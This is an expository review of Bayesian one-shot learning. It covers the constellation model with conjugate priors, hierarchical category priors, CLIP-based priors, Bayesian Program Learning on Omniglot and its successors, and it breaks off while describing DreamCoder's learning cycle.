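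The ordering rule made the sum feasible to compute, but it also meant that some photographs had to be altered before the system could learn from them. In an upright object such as a lamp, the parts lie one above another, so their left-to-right order is almost random. Li and colleagues therefore rotated the images of mainly vertical categories to an arbitrary angle. They also flipped some images by hand so that all the motorbikes, for example, faced the same way.

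### A prior that keeps the integral solvable

Even when the assignment is known, the system has to average its predictions over all possible values of the 107 parameters. Li and colleagues rejected MCMC because a random walk in more than 100 dimensions would take too long and choosing a sampling scheme was "something of an art". Maximum likelihood and MAP estimation avoid the averaging, but they rely on the posterior having a single sharp peak, which it rarely has after only a few photographs.

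Their solution was a conjugate prior, one chosen so that the posterior belongs to the same family of distributions. The learner can then update a few summary numbers instead of computing an integral. For a bell curve whose mean and variance are both unknown, the conjugate prior is the Normal–Wishart distribution.

A single measurement, such as the distance between two parts, illustrates the calculation. Suppose the learner estimates a mean of 30 pixels and a variance of 100 from earlier categories. The prior gives the mean the weight of one observation and the variance the weight of four, so the learner stores the variance as a sum of squares of 400. In the one training photograph, the distance is 50 pixels.

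- The mean moves to the weighted average of 30 and 50, which is 40.
- The sum of squares grows by half the squared gap between 30 and 50, from 400 to 600. The weight behind it rises from four to five, so the typical variance becomes 120.
- The prediction for the next photograph follows a Student's t distribution, which resembles a bell curve but has heavier tails. It has its centre at 40 and a scale of about 13 pixels.

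Maximum likelihood would again shrink the width to zero, so Li and colleagues could not report maximum-likelihood results for a single image. Their MAP method also failed to converge in that case.

Conjugate priors of this kind are still used. *BayPrAnoMeta* (2026) applies one to spotting defective products from a few images of normal ones. It includes a proof that the prediction stays well defined even with fewer example images than numbers describing each image, when an ordinary covariance estimate cannot be inverted.

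### Why the hidden assignment still requires approximation

The closed formula holds only if the learner knows which region is which part. Each possible assignment of regions to parts in the training photograph gives a different Normal–Wishart posterior, so the exact posterior after one photograph is a weighted mixture of 4,845 of them. After six photographs, the mixture has 4,845^6 terms, or about 10^22.

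The system therefore uses variational inference, approximating the mixture with a single Normal–Wishart distribution and treating the assignments as independent of the parameters. It alternates between calculating the probability of each assignment in each photograph, given the current distribution over parameters, and updating that distribution with each assignment weighted by its probability. For six photographs, it computes about 29,000 assignment probabilities per round instead of considering 10^22 combinations. It generally converged within 100 rounds, and learning a category from fewer than ten images took less than a minute on a 2.8 GHz computer.

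A cluttered photograph probably gives the posterior several peaks, since four regions of the background could pass for an object, and variational inference may find only one peak. In 2003 Li and colleagues found that repeated runs from different random starting points gave almost the same classifications. This suggests that the starting point matters little, but it doesn't show that the result is close to the exact posterior, which they did not compute.

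*Learning Generative Visual Models from Few Training Examples* (Li, Fergus and Perona, 2004) tested a faster version of the original method, which takes in one photograph at a time and keeps only a summary of the earlier ones. It needed about six seconds per image, a sixth of the original method's time. But because it is approximate, its results depended heavily on the order of the photographs, whereas the results of exact inference do not.

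### A prior from cats, faces and aeroplanes

For the 101-category tests, Li and colleagues built the prior from maximum-likelihood models of spotted cats, faces and aeroplanes. They trained ten models of each category and fitted a Normal–Wishart distribution to the resulting 30 points in the space of 107 parameters. The average of the 30 models became the centre of the prior. They based most of the prior's other settings on the typical variances within the models and the spread of the models around their average.

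A prior learned from aeroplanes can help a system learn about pianos. Li and colleagues offered an explanation after they trained some models on background clutter and found that these lay in a different region of the parameter space from models of real objects. In a real category, the same parts recur from one image to the next, with a similar look and in similar positions. The prior steers learning towards parameter values with this consistency, and away from the chance patterns that four regions of background might form in a single photograph.

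The figure of 30 models overstates the evidence behind the prior, because the models covered only three categories. Ten models of spotted cats provide good information about spotted cats, but learning a new kind of object depends on how categories differ from one another, and the prior had only three examples of that. Those three categories were also among the 101 used for testing, so for them the prior did not come strictly from other objects.

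### Results from one photograph and from fifteen

The first tests covered faces, motorbikes, aeroplanes and spotted cats, with the prior for each built from the other three. The system had to separate 50 photographs of the object from 50 of random scenes. With the prior alone, it did no better than guessing. After training on a single photograph of a face, it detected 82% of the face images and raised false alarms on 18% of the random scenes.

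For the larger test, the researchers took category names from illustrated dictionary entries and collected between 45 and 400 images of each from Google. The 2004 results used a different score, the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random picture of the object gets a higher rating than a random background picture. With one training image, the Bayesian method averaged 71%, and the best categories scored above 80%. With three images, it averaged about 75%, while maximum likelihood was still at chance. By 15 images, the two methods performed equally well.

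The Bayesian method benefited both from its prior and from averaging over parameter values instead of choosing the most probable set. When Li and colleagues gave the MAP method the same prior in the 2006 experiments, the full Bayesian method was still consistently better on small training sets.

Telling an object from clutter is much easier than saying what the object is. When the system had to choose among all 101 categories, it was right 10.4% of the time after three training images per category, 13.9% after six and 17.7% after fifteen. Guessing would be right about 1% of the time. Four small greyscale patches may be enough to tell a piano from a random scene, but evidently they are not enough to tell it from many of the hundred other categories.

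The model did poorly on some categories even in the easier test. After learning from one photograph, it had an error rate of 35% for crocodiles and 42% for mayflies, compared with 50% for guessing. The feature detector often found few regions on the animal. The photographs also showed crocodiles and mayflies from many angles, but the model allowed only one arrangement of parts and assumed that all four parts were visible. Across all the categories, though, feature detection quality correlated only very weakly with performance, so a better detector alone would probably not have fixed the problem.

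### How much the prior mattered

Li and colleagues had expected maximum likelihood to need around 100 images to catch up, since it has to estimate so many parameters. When it needed only 15, they blamed their own prior as too simple. They wrote that Bayesian methods "live and die by the quality of the prior that is used".

They tested this with artificial data, in which the system learned a triangle using three different priors, built around a triangle, a trapezium and a square. Maximum likelihood needed more than 100 examples to match the Bayesian method with the triangular prior, but fewer than 30 to match it with either of the others. The learner and the data were the same, so the difference came entirely from the prior. This was a mild test, because a square and a trapezium are still compact arrangements of parts. The 2004 paper warned that misleading prior information could reduce performance,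 and gave the mayfly as an example.

They also tried making the prior from more categories. They drew models from a pool of 20 randomly chosen categories, added them to the prior one at a time, and measured the average error on 30 other categories. The error tended to fall as the number of categories in the prior rose from one to eight, but the trend was less clear after that.

A simple calculation suggests a reason. Suppose the true means of different categories vary around an overall average with variance T, and the learner's initial prior for that average also has variance T. Once the learner knows the means of J categories, it predicts the mean of the next one with variance T × (1 + 1/(J + 1)). That is 1.5T after one category, 1.11T after eight and 1.05T after twenty. Additional categories make the estimate of the average more precise, but the new category can still differ from the average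 as much as categories usually do. To get a narrower prior, the learner needs some idea of which earlier categories the new one resembles.

### Borrowing from the nearest relatives

Li and colleagues asked in 2006 whether a prior with several peaks would work better than one with a single peak. *One-Shot Learning with a Hierarchical Nonparametric Bayesian Model* (Salakhutdinov, Tenenbaum and Torralba, 2012) developed this idea by arranging categories in a tree. Categories such as "cow" and "sheep" share a super-category, and each super-category has its own prior for the means and variances of its members. The model must learn the super-categories itself.

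The variances are as important as the means because they determine which differences matter. Suppose a learner describes objects by colour and shape, and has found that vehicles of one type vary widely in colour (a standard deviation of 10) but little in shape (1), while fruits of one type vary little in colour (1) and more in shape (5). It then sees one example of a new category and a second object that differs from it by 8 in colour and 1 in shape. If the new category is a type of vehicle, the squared distance, measured in standard deviations, is 0.64 + 1 = 1.64, so the two objects are a likely match. If it is a type of fruit, the squared distance is 64 + 0.04 = 64.04, so they almost certainly belong to different categories. One example doesn't show how much its category varies, so the learner has to learn this from related categories.

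The learner also has to work out which categories are related. "Nonparametric" in the title means that the number of super-categories is not fixed in advance. The prior over trees uses the Chinese restaurant process, in which a new category joins an existing super-category with probability proportional to the number of categories already in it, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant. With groups of six and three categories and a constant of 1, these probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The learner then multiplies each by the probability of the new example under that option. If the example is four times as probable under the smaller group as under the larger one, and half as probable under a new group as under the larger one, the posteriors are 0.65 for the smaller group, 0.32 for the larger and 0.03 for a new one.

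Because the number of possible trees grows very quickly with the number of categories, Salakhutdinov and colleagues use MCMC. The sampler first draws new means and variances for the categories and super-categories while holding the tree fixed. It then holds those values fixed and resamples each category's place in the tree, using the probabilities just described, and repeats the two steps. When a new category arrives with a single example, the system can quickly infer its super-category, and from that a mean and a measure of similarity. This kind of sampler can still mix slowly when it has to split a badly formed group by moving members out one at a time.

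Salakhutdinov and colleagues tested the model on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and on the MSR Cambridge photographs of everyday objects and scenes. On both, it learned useful representations of new categories from one example and did significantly better than simpler hierarchical Bayesian models. It could also identify new categories among unlabelled images. MNIST is a test with a very small tree of categories, because the model can draw on at most nine other digits when it learns a new one.

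A more recent method finds relatives by name. In *PMCE* (2026), a language encoder compares the name of a new class with the names of known ones, and the average of the nearest classes' image features becomes the prior mean. The estimate for the new class is then

estimate = α × (mean of the new examples) + (1 − α) × (prior mean), with α = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

If a single example is as noisy as the prior is vague, the two get equal weight. This approach depends on categories with similar names looking alike, whereas the 2012 model infers the related categories from the example image. It could therefore go wrong with a seahorse and a horse, which have similar names but look different.

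### Priors on priors

Hierarchy lets the learner get its prior for a new category from experience, but somebody still has to choose a prior at the top level. The new category's prior depends on the settings of its super-category, and those settings have a hyperprior. Adding another level makes it possible to learn the hyperprior as well, but the new level needs a prior of its own.

In *The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories*, Henderson, Goodman and colleagues (2010) analyse this regress using scientific theories as the example. They point out that the modeller always has to fix the set of options at the highest level, along with the probabilities that connect each level to the one below. They defend hierarchy on the grounds that assumptions at the top can be more general than those a single-level model would need, and are often less demanding. It takes less knowledge to say that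 categories fall into groups of some kind than to say how much the colour of a car varies.

Henderson and colleagues also show that more data can reverse a choice made at a higher level. In their example, a learner fits a curve to noisy points and must choose between two families of curves, polynomials and sums of sine waves, which start with equal probability. The points come from a cubic polynomial, but the learner favours sine waves when it has few observations and comes to prefer polynomials only as the data accumulate. A learner that has seen few relevant cases may therefore make the wrong choice at the higher level, and one-shot learning would then rely on that mistake.

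The hyperprior loses influence as the number of related tasks grows. In the calculation with variance T above, its initial guess about the average category has a weight of 1/(J + 1) after J categories, which is a quarter after three categories and 1% after 99. Adding photographs to existing categories hardly changes this weight. Dividing categories into super-categories makes each prior more specific but leaves fewer categories to estimate it from. A tree with 100 categories in 25 groups has four per group, so the hyperprior still has about a fifth of the weight in each.

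*Hierarchical priors*, in the manual for the widely used Bayesian statistics program Stan, similarly advises modellers to make sure that their results are not too sensitive to hyperpriors, because these often govern only a handful of lower-level parameters. It adds that the learner can't avoid a hyperprior by using maximum likelihood at the upper level, which fails there as it does with a single number. The likelihood grows without limit as the variation between categories shrinks towards zero and the category values cluster around their average.

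There is some mathematical evidence that the regress can be harmless. Roberts and Rosenthal (2001), in *Infinite hierarchies and prior distributions*, studied what happens to a prior as the number of levels above it goes to infinity. For parameters that set the location of a distribution, such as the mean of a bell curve, and for some related cases, the limit often does not depend on the exact form of the random step the modeller chooses to link one level to the next. But they designed this construction to produce non-informative priors, which favour no particular values and so are of little use for learning from one example.

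*Risk and Regret of Hierarchical Bayesian Learners* bounds how much worse a hierarchical learner's predictions can be than those of the best single model chosen in hindsight. The bounds suggest that hierarchical priors often have little downside in practice, which is a good reason to use a hierarchy when related tasks are available. The hierarchy doesn't help with a task unlike the earlier ones, because what it has learned may not apply.

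The influence of the features does not fade with experience in the same way. Li and colleagues acknowledged that their textured patches were a poor choice for objects such as bottles, which people recognise by their outline. A model of patches cannot express an outline, however many categories it learns from, because outlines are not in its hypothesis space. In *Learning with Hierarchical-Deep Models*, Salakhutdinov, Tenenbaum and Torralba later addressed this by combining the category tree with a neural network that learns its features from data, so that the tree's priors applied to learned features. The modeller then chooses the network and the training images instead of the features.

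### The same photographs with learned features

Systems from 2026 show how much the features matter. *DEFTS* (Zeng, 2026) uses CLIP, a network trained on more than 400 million images paired with text, which represents pictures and phrases as points in the same space. The method places a bell-curve prior for each class around the point for a phrase naming it, such as "a photo of a dog", and treats the training images as noisy observations of the class's true centre. It also discards the directions in which the class names do not differ. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the points for the phrase and the images, given by a closed formula much like the one for the distance between two parts.

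The table gives the percentage of images that three methods classified correctly. The first uses only the class names. The second ignores the names and assigns each image to the class whose two training images have the nearest average. The third is Zeng's combination.

| Dataset | Names only, no images | Two images per class, no names | Two images per class with a prior from names |
|---|---|---|---|
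| Caltech101 (the objects collected by Li and colleagues) | 94.6 | 91.1 | 95.6 |
| Food101 (dishes) | 93.1 | 75.7 | 92.8 |
| FGVC Aircraft (aircraft models) | 32.2 | 34.6 | 44.6 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images of land) | 61.2 | 67.6 | 68.7 |

On Caltech101, comparing averages of CLIP features, with no prior on the classes, gets 91% right from two images per class, while the constellation model got 17.7% from fifteen. The test procedures differ, but not enough to explain the gap. Most of the improvement comes from the features, which CLIP learned from 400 million images. Those images probably included many pianos and crocodiles, so the network had already seen these categories even though they were new to the classifier.

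Choosing a prior is still a problem, especially with only one image per class. Zeng's method estimates from the data how much weight to give the class names and the images, but this takes at least two images of each class, because one image gives no information about the variation within its class. For the one-image case, Zeng attributes 10% of the observed spread to noise and 90% to the prior, based on results with more images. The weights are then nearly equal on every dataset. Fixing them at half gives an average accuracy of 77.16% over twelve datasets, compared with 77.12% for the Bayesian formula. With 16 images per class, when the weights can be estimated from the data, the formula's accuracy is 84.6%, compared with 80.3% for fixed weights.

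Maniamfu, Kiketa and colleagues (2026), in *LE-GDA*, had the same problem with a different classifier for CLIP features. With one image per class they could not estimate any covariance, so they assumed that classes vary equally in every direction. The 2012 model instead borrowed variances from related categories. Their method also uses extra labelled images to choose some of its settings, so even its one-image results depend on more than one example per class.

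Adding the names to two training images raises accuracy by 17 percentage points on photographs of food, but by about one point on satellite images, which are unlike most of CLIP's training data. This is a case of prior shift, in which the earlier experience fits the new task poorly.

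## Learning handwritten characters as drawing programs

Greyscale patches suit textured objects better than objects that people recognise by their outlines. Handwritten characters are better described by the pen movements that produce them, which a designer can specify explicitly. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) presents Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), a learner that represents each character as a short program for drawing it. Given one image of an unfamiliar letter, BPL infers programs that could have produced it, then uses them to recognise the letter in someone else's handwriting, draw new examples of it, or invent other letters for the same alphabet.

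### The Omniglot data

To train and test the system, Lake and colleagues assembled Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. They took printed alphabets from the website omniglot.com, including Hebrew, Korean and some invented for television shows and video games, and paid people online to copy them with a mouse or trackpad. Each image comes with a recording of the pen's path over time, which gives the order and direction of the strokes. In *One-shot learning by inverting a compositional causal process*, a 2013 forerunner of the work, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum compared the dataset to MNIST turned on its side. MNIST has ten digits with 6,000 training examples each, while Omniglot has over 1,600 characters with 20 examples each.

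BPL learns its prior from a background set of 30 of the alphabets, which have 964 characters in total and include the most familiar alphabets, such as Latin, Greek and Japanese. All the tests use characters from the other 20 alphabets, and for these BPL receives only the images, without the pen recordings.

### From a program to an image

BPL separates a character type, such as the letter h, from a token, which is one particular drawing of it. Write c for the type, d1 to dM for M drawings of it, and x1 to xM for the images of those drawings. Their joint probability is

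P(c, d1, …, dM, x1, …, xM) = P(c) × Π P(dm | c) × P(xm | dm), multiplied over the M drawings

P(c) is the prior over characters, P(dm | c) describes how drawings of one character vary, and P(xm | dm) describes how a pen path turns into pixels. Sampling from the three in turn produces a character. For a letter like h, the steps could go as follows:

1. Sample the number of strokes, in this case two. A stroke lasts from pressing the pen down to lifting it up.
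2. Sample the number of sub-strokes in each stroke. These are simple movements with brief pauses between them. Here the upright has one and the arch has two.
3. Choose a primitive for each sub-stroke from a library of 1,250 typical pen movements. The probability of each primitive depends on the one before it.
4. Sample the exact curve. Each primitive has a bell-curve distribution over the positions of five control points, which determine a smooth curve, and another distribution over sizes.
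5. Sample a relation that fixes where each new stroke begins. It begins somewhere along an earlier stroke with probability 0.50, in a position unrelated to the others with probability 0.34, at the end of an earlier stroke with probability 0.11, and at the start of one with probability 0.05. Here the arch begins partway along the upright, which completes the type.
6. To make a token, add small random changes to the control points, the sizes and the point of attachment, then rescale and shift the whole drawing.
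7. Lay ink along the path, blur it, and sample each of the 105 × 105 pixels as black or white.

The prior probability of a character is therefore a product of simple factors:

P(c) = P(number of strokes) × Π P(stroke i) × P(relation i | earlier strokes), multiplied over the strokes

Lake and colleagues estimated most of these distributions from the background alphabets. This makes the prior hierarchical, since what BPL learns from Greek and Japanese sets the prior probabilities of characters in an alphabet it was not trained on.

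### Finding programs that fit an image

To learn from one image, BPL has to run the process backwards. A character with four sub-strokes has 1,250^4, or about 2.4 trillion, possible sequences of primitives, and each sequence allows many relations, positions and exact curves. Lake and colleagues found generic MCMC slow and "poor at switching between different parses", where a parse is one way of dividing the image into ordered strokes. This is what one would expect when the posterior has separate peaks. They turned instead to a search that takes its proposals from the image:

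1. Thin the ink until every line is one pixel wide, and convert the result into a graph whose nodes are the line ends and junctions.
2. Trace the graph with an imaginary pen until it has covered every line. At each junction, choose the next move at random, with probability proportional to exp(−λ × angle of turn). Lifting the pen counts as a turn of 45 degrees, and retracing a line as one of 90. If λ is 0.05 per degree, going straight on is about four times as probable as a turn of 28 degrees.
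3. Repeat with different values of λ until there are 150 parses or 100 distinct strokes.
4. Divide the strokes into sub-strokes, match each sub-stroke to a primitive, and keep the five parses with the highest prior probability.
5. Adjust the curves, sizes and positions of these five to fit the original pixels. Then search for the best stroke order, stroke directions and relations, and try splitting and merging strokes.
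6. Run a short MCMC walk around each parse, varying the type while holding the drawing fixed, and keep ten samples.

In step 5, the program tries every combination of stroke order and direction for characters with up to five strokes, which is at most 5! × 2^5 = 3,840 arrangements. For characters with more strokes, it tries a random selection.

The five parses then approximate the whole posterior. Each has a weight proportional to its prior times its likelihood, the weights add up to 1, and every other program gets probability zero. This reduces the marginal likelihood from a sum over every possible program to a sum of five terms. If the imaginary pen never traces the character correctly, the later steps can make only limited repairs, and no theorem bounds the resulting error.

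The weights are also very uneven. In one example from Lake and colleagues, the five best parses have log scores of −505, −593, −655, −695 and −723. The best is e^88, or about 10^38, times as probable as the next, so the list hardly differs from a MAP estimate. Lake and colleagues attribute this more to the model than to the search. The model treats pixels as independent given the drawing. If each of 100 pixels is twice as likely under one parse as under another, the likelihood ratio is 2^100, or about 10^30, even when all 100 reflect the same slight bend in one line. With these weights, BPL would use the same parse almost every time it drew a new example. For that task, Lake and colleagues kept ten parses and replaced the weights with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down the ranking, which gives the best parse 34% of the total. The new weights produce more varied drawings but do not follow from Bayes'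 rule.

### Recognising a character after one example

To compare a new image with a training image, BPL takes each parse of the training image, adjusts the drawing to fit the new image as well as it can, and scores the result:

P(new image | training image) ≈ Σ weight of parse i × max over d of [P(new image | d) × P(d | type i)], summed over the five parses

An exact calculation would integrate over all possible drawings d, whereas this formula uses only the best one. BPL also compares the images in the other direction, fitting parses of the new image to the training image, and combines the two scores. Under exact inference the second score would not change the ranking of the candidates, but it improved the results in pilot tests, which shows that the approximation has a noticeable effect.

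With 20 candidate characters and five parses in each direction, one test image needs 200 separate fits, and the full test of 400 images needs 80,000. *BPL model for one-shot learning*, the guide to the published code, warns that most of the experiments need a cluster of processors to finish in a reasonable time. The code includes a faster, cruder mode that skips the detailed fitting of strokes, but Lake and colleagues did not use it for their results.

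In each trial of the test, the learner saw one image of a new character and had to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet, drawn by someone else. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. BPL made errors on 3.3% of trials and people on 4.5%, or roughly 13 and 18 mistakes in 400. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. In *The Omniglot challenge*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) add that the participants answered quickly and had no incentive to be accurate, so people may be able to do better.

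The neural networks of the time did worse than BPL. A convolutional network, the standard kind for images, had an error rate of 13.5% after learning to tell the 964 background characters apart. A Siamese network, which learns to judge whether two images show the same character, had an error rate of 8.0%, helped by distorted copies of the training images. The model from Salakhutdinov, Tenenbaum and Torralba's work on photographs, which combines a category tree with learned features, had an error rate of 34.8%. These comparisons favour BPL in that it learned from pen recordings as well as images, while the networks had only images.

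### What happens without parts of the model

Lake and colleagues tested which parts of their model mattered by disabling them one at a time. When the model had to represent each character as a single continuous curve instead of a combination of strokes, its error rate rose to 14.0%.

Errors rose to 11.0% when the researchers disrupted what the model had learned about variation between drawings. They tripled the settings that control how far control points, sizes and attachments can move from one drawing to the next. Suppose a control point in the new image lies three standard deviations from its position in the training image. Under the learned setting, the match is about 90 times less probable than a perfect one. With a standard deviation three times as large, it is only 1.6 times less probable, so a wrong character can fit almost as well as the right one. As with the vehicles and fruits,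 a learner with one example has to use related categories to estimate how much members of the new category vary.

The rest of the learned prior made almost no difference to recognition. Lake and colleagues replaced the learned distributions over curves, sizes and starting positions with uniform ones, and allowed only unrelated strokes. The error rate was 3.5%, about one more mistake in 400 trials than with the full prior. They explain that natural parses often fit the pixels better than unnatural ones, so the image largely determines the parse.

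Lake and colleagues also trained BPL on only five background alphabets, which is closer to the number most people know. The library shrank to 350 primitives, yet the error rates for two different sets of five were 4.3% and 4.0%. The convolutional network's error rates rose to 24.0% and 22.3%. BPL had a slight advantage because its ink settings were not re-estimated from the smaller sets. Even so, the result suggests that BPL needs few alphabets because its structure already contains much of what the network has to learn.

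### Drawing tests with human judges

Recognition uses only part of what a drawing program contains, so Lake and colleagues also asked people and BPL to draw, and had judges guess which drawings came from the machine. A score of 50% means the judges could not tell the difference. The last column gives results with parts of the learned prior disrupted, as described in brackets.

| Task | BPL (%) | Without composition (%) | With learned settings disrupted (%) |
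|---|---|---|---|
| Draw new examples of a character seen once | 52 | 65 | 80 (three times the variation) |
| Draw a given character, shown as a film | 59 | – | 71 (random stroke order and direction) |
| Invent a character for an unfamiliar alphabet | 49 | – | 69 (uniform prior on strokes, no relations) |
| Invent a character freely | 51 | 68 | 64 (uniform prior on strokes, no relations) |

The films were the hardest test for BPL because they showed the order and direction of the strokes, which a finished drawing doesn't show. Six of the 30 judges did reliably better than chance.

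The learned preferences for particular strokes matter much more when BPL invents characters than when it recognizes them. When BPL copies a character, the image constrains the strokes, and judges identified the machine only 54% of the time even with a uniform prior on strokes. When it invents a character, there is no image to correct a poor prior, and switching to a uniform prior raised the judges' identification rate from 49% to 69%.

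To invent characters for an alphabet, BPL used an extended prior that favours strokes already inferred from that alphabet's examples. The Chinese restaurant process governs this reuse, as it did the grouping of categories in photographs. Lake and colleagues set its constant to 0.001, so with ten stored strokes the chance of creating a new one is about 1 in 10,000. Because the prior samples strokes almost independently, its characters had too much overlap between strokes and were sometimes too large for the page. Lake and colleagues had to correct it using hand-chosen measures.

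In a control experiment for the alphabet test, Lake and colleagues assigned BPL's inventions to the wrong alphabets, and the judges still scored 49%. Passing the test therefore required plausible new characters, but not a match with the alphabet's style. Some conditions also made the machine harder to spot. Human participants had three seconds to draw each invented character, which ruled out elaborate designs. For the copying task, Lake and colleagues set the size of BPL's drawings by hand to match the human ones, so that judges could not use size as a clue.

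### What the designers supplied

BPL's prior comes partly from its designers and partly from data. The table separates the two.

| Part of the model | Designed by hand | Learned from the background alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes | Division into strokes and sub-strokes, smooth curves with five control points | The primitives, their typical shapes and sizes, and which tend to follow which |
| Layout | Four kinds of relation | How common each relation is, where strokes tend to start |
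| Variation between drawings | Which quantities can vary, and bell-curve distributions for them | How much each quantity varies |
| Image | The procedures for ink, blur and pixel noise, and the permitted range of noise | Two settings for ink, typical changes of scale and position |

A substantial part of BPL is learned from data. The primitives come from about 55,000 recorded sub-strokes, which a clustering algorithm sorted into 1,250 groups. To estimate the relations and the variation between drawings, Lake and colleagues fitted about 1,600 programs to 800 background images. But learning could only fill in the numbers in a structure they had already chosen. They acknowledge that causal representations, the parts of the model that mirror how people produce characters, are "prewired" in BPL.

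They also list structure that people see in characters but BPL does not represent. BPL doesn't explicitly represent parallel lines or symmetry, and it can't treat the crossbar of a 7 as optional. It represents how the start of a stroke attaches to other strokes, but not how the end does. Training it on more background alphabets would not add this structure.

### Does success show more than knowledge of handwriting?

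A sceptic can argue that BPL does well because its designers built in their knowledge of handwriting. Telling a learner that characters consist of pen strokes, and that strokes attach to each other in four ways, solves much of the problem in advance. BPL recognised characters almost as well with a uniform prior on strokes, and it lost little accuracy with a sixth of the background alphabets. These results give the objection some support, since they suggest that recognition depends mostly on the hand-designed structure.

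Feinman and Lake (2020) argue in *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* that building a structured hypothesis space takes a great deal of knowledge of the subject, and that rigid assumptions introduce bias when they are wrong. For example, BPL assumes that strokes are largely independent, so characters sampled from its original prior are less complex than real ones.

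The tests with disabled parts partly answer this by showing that knowledge of strokes isn't enough. BPL also needs to combine strokes and to learn how much drawings vary. Lake and colleagues call these ingredients compositionality and learning to learn, and neither is specific to handwriting. However, every version they tested still drew characters with curves from a simulated pen. Their comparison shows that several strokes describe a character better than one long curve does, which is itself a fact about handwriting. It can't show how well the same principles would work without a designer who knew the subject.

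Lake and colleagues also sketch how the approach could extend to speech. Phonemes would replace sub-strokes, syllables would replace strokes, and a model of how the mouth and throat produce sound would replace the pen. They report that a prototype with composition and learning to learn, but no causal model of speech, captured some of the ways people learn new spoken words, such as English speakers learning Japanese ones. This is evidence that the principles can carry over to another subject, though someone still has to decide that words consist of phonemes and syllables. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026), a survey of concept learning, describes a similar case in which robots infer programs from schematic drawings, using a vocabulary of instructions such as grabbing an object or changing a colour.

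How much the objection matters depends on the purpose of the model. For a psychologist, built-in knowledge is acceptable if people have it too. In 2019, Lake and colleagues argued that people never learn characters from scratch, and that the strong assumptions, though controversial, were so far necessary for learning from a few alphabets. Some evidence suggests that people recognise letters partly by working out how to write them, including activity in brain regions involved in movement when people look at letters. For an engineer who wants a system to handle an unfamiliar kind of problem, built-in knowledge is a drawback, because someone has to supply it again for each new subject. Lake and colleagues suggest that a further level of hierarchy might learn the causal structure itself, but BPL has no such level.

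### The five tasks since 2015

Omniglot became a popular benchmark, though mostly for recognition. In a 2019 review, Lake and colleagues found that researchers had made the test easier. Many took the candidate characters from different alphabets, so the characters looked less alike, and created extra training characters by rotating existing ones. The effect was large for prototypical networks, which learn from thousands of small practice tests and assign a new image to the class with the nearest example. Their error rate was 4.0% on the easier test, but 13.7% when Lake and colleagues retrained them for the original one. With only five alphabets to train on, it was about 30%.

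One network, the attentive recurrent comparator, beat BPL at recognizing characters from a single alphabet, with an error rate of 1.5%. It trained on four times as many character classes as BPL and on distorted copies of the images, and it can only compare images. By 2019, no new system had attempted all five of the original tasks (recognition and the four drawing tasks).

Recognition on the easier version of the test is now close to perfect. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) lists a 2022 method that is 98.7% accurate at choosing among 20 characters after one example of each. The paper also describes Omniglot as relatively simple compared with natural images.

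Work on the drawing tasks has gone further towards replacing BPL's hand-designed parts. Feinman and Lake's generative neuro-symbolic model keeps BPL's three levels, strokes and simulated ink, but uses neural networks to determine where each stroke starts and what path it takes, given the drawing so far. The model can therefore learn how strokes depend on each other without a list of possible relations. Its error rate on the original recognition test was 5.7%, about ten more mistakes in 400 than BPL. Feinman and Lake attribute BPL's lower error rate to its rigid relations, and their own model sometimes leaves gaps where strokes should join. However, it generates new characters straight from its prior, without BPL's corrections for overlap, and they look more like real ones than BPL's do.

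They tested four of the five tasks, omitting the invention of characters for a particular alphabet, and used no human judges. Inference still relies on five parses found by random tracing, so their changes improved the prior much more than the search.

A companion study, *Generating new concepts with hybrid neuro-symbolic models* (2020), compared several ways of combining neural networks with explicit strokes. The model with the most compositional structure assigned the highest probability to characters absent from its training data. More generic networks assigned these characters lower probability, and the characters they generated were closer to the training examples.

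*Drawing out of Distribution with Neuro-Symbolic Generative Models* (Liang, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2022) introduced DooD, a system that doesn't need pen recordings. DooD learns to redraw images with smooth curves, and uses amortised inference to propose strokes quickly instead of searching for them. It covers three of the five tasks. In the original recognition test, it was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Feinman and Lake's model and 96.7% for BPL, but those two had pen recordings and compared images in both directions.

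DooD's advantage is that it works on other kinds of drawing. After training only on handwritten digits, it could redraw Japanese characters, Omniglot letters and doodles of cars with few visible errors. Part of this ability comes from building drawings out of pen strokes, which both successors keep from BPL. When Liang and colleagues used a general neural network in place of the component that draws explicit curves, the copies became blurry, strokes went missing, and the system redrew one Omniglot character as a 9.

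## Learning the representation as well as the concept

BPL's designers supplied its vocabulary of pen strokes, which would be no use for editing text or sorting lists. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2021) described a system that builds much of its vocabulary itself, by solving easy problems and reusing pieces of the solutions.

### A prior over programs

DreamCoder represents a concept as a program, such as one that turns the list [1 2 3] into [2 4 6]. Its prior is a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules for assembling programs from a library of operations. At each point the grammar chooses the next operation with some probability, and the prior probability of the whole program is the product of these choices:

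P(program | library) = Π P(operation i | library), multiplied over every operation in the program

Each additional operation multiplies a program's prior probability by a number below 1, so longer programs are less probable. With 20 equally probable operations, a three-operation program has a prior of 1/8,000, and a ten-operation program has a prior of about 10^-13.

The number of possible programs grows at the same rate. There are 20^5 = 3.2 million strings of five operations, which a computer checking a million per second could test in about three seconds. The 10^13 strings of ten operations would take about four months, and strings of fifteen would take a million years. Many of these strings are not valid programs, such as those that add a number to a list, but the growth is still exponential.

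The prior also determines how long a search takes. Probabilities add up to at most 1, so no more than 1/p programs can have a prior of p or higher. A search that tries programs from most to least probable therefore reaches any program with prior p within 1/p attempts. If the system can raise the prior of useful programs, it will find them sooner.

### How DreamCoder learns

The system starts with a small library and between 100 and 200 training tasks from one subject. Each task consists of a few examples of what the program should do. DreamCoder then repeats a cycle of three phases, which Ellis and colleagues named after waking and sleeping:

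1. **Waking.** For each task in a random batch, the system tries programs in the order that a neural network suggests, until it runs out of time. It keeps up to five that solve the task, preferring those with the highest posterior probability.
2. **Abstraction.** It looks for pieces that recur in the solutions and adds the most useful ones to the library as new operations.
3. **Dreaming.** It trains the network to predict which operations will solve a task. Half of the training uses real tasks that the system has solved. The other half uses invented tasks, which it makes by running random programs from the current library.

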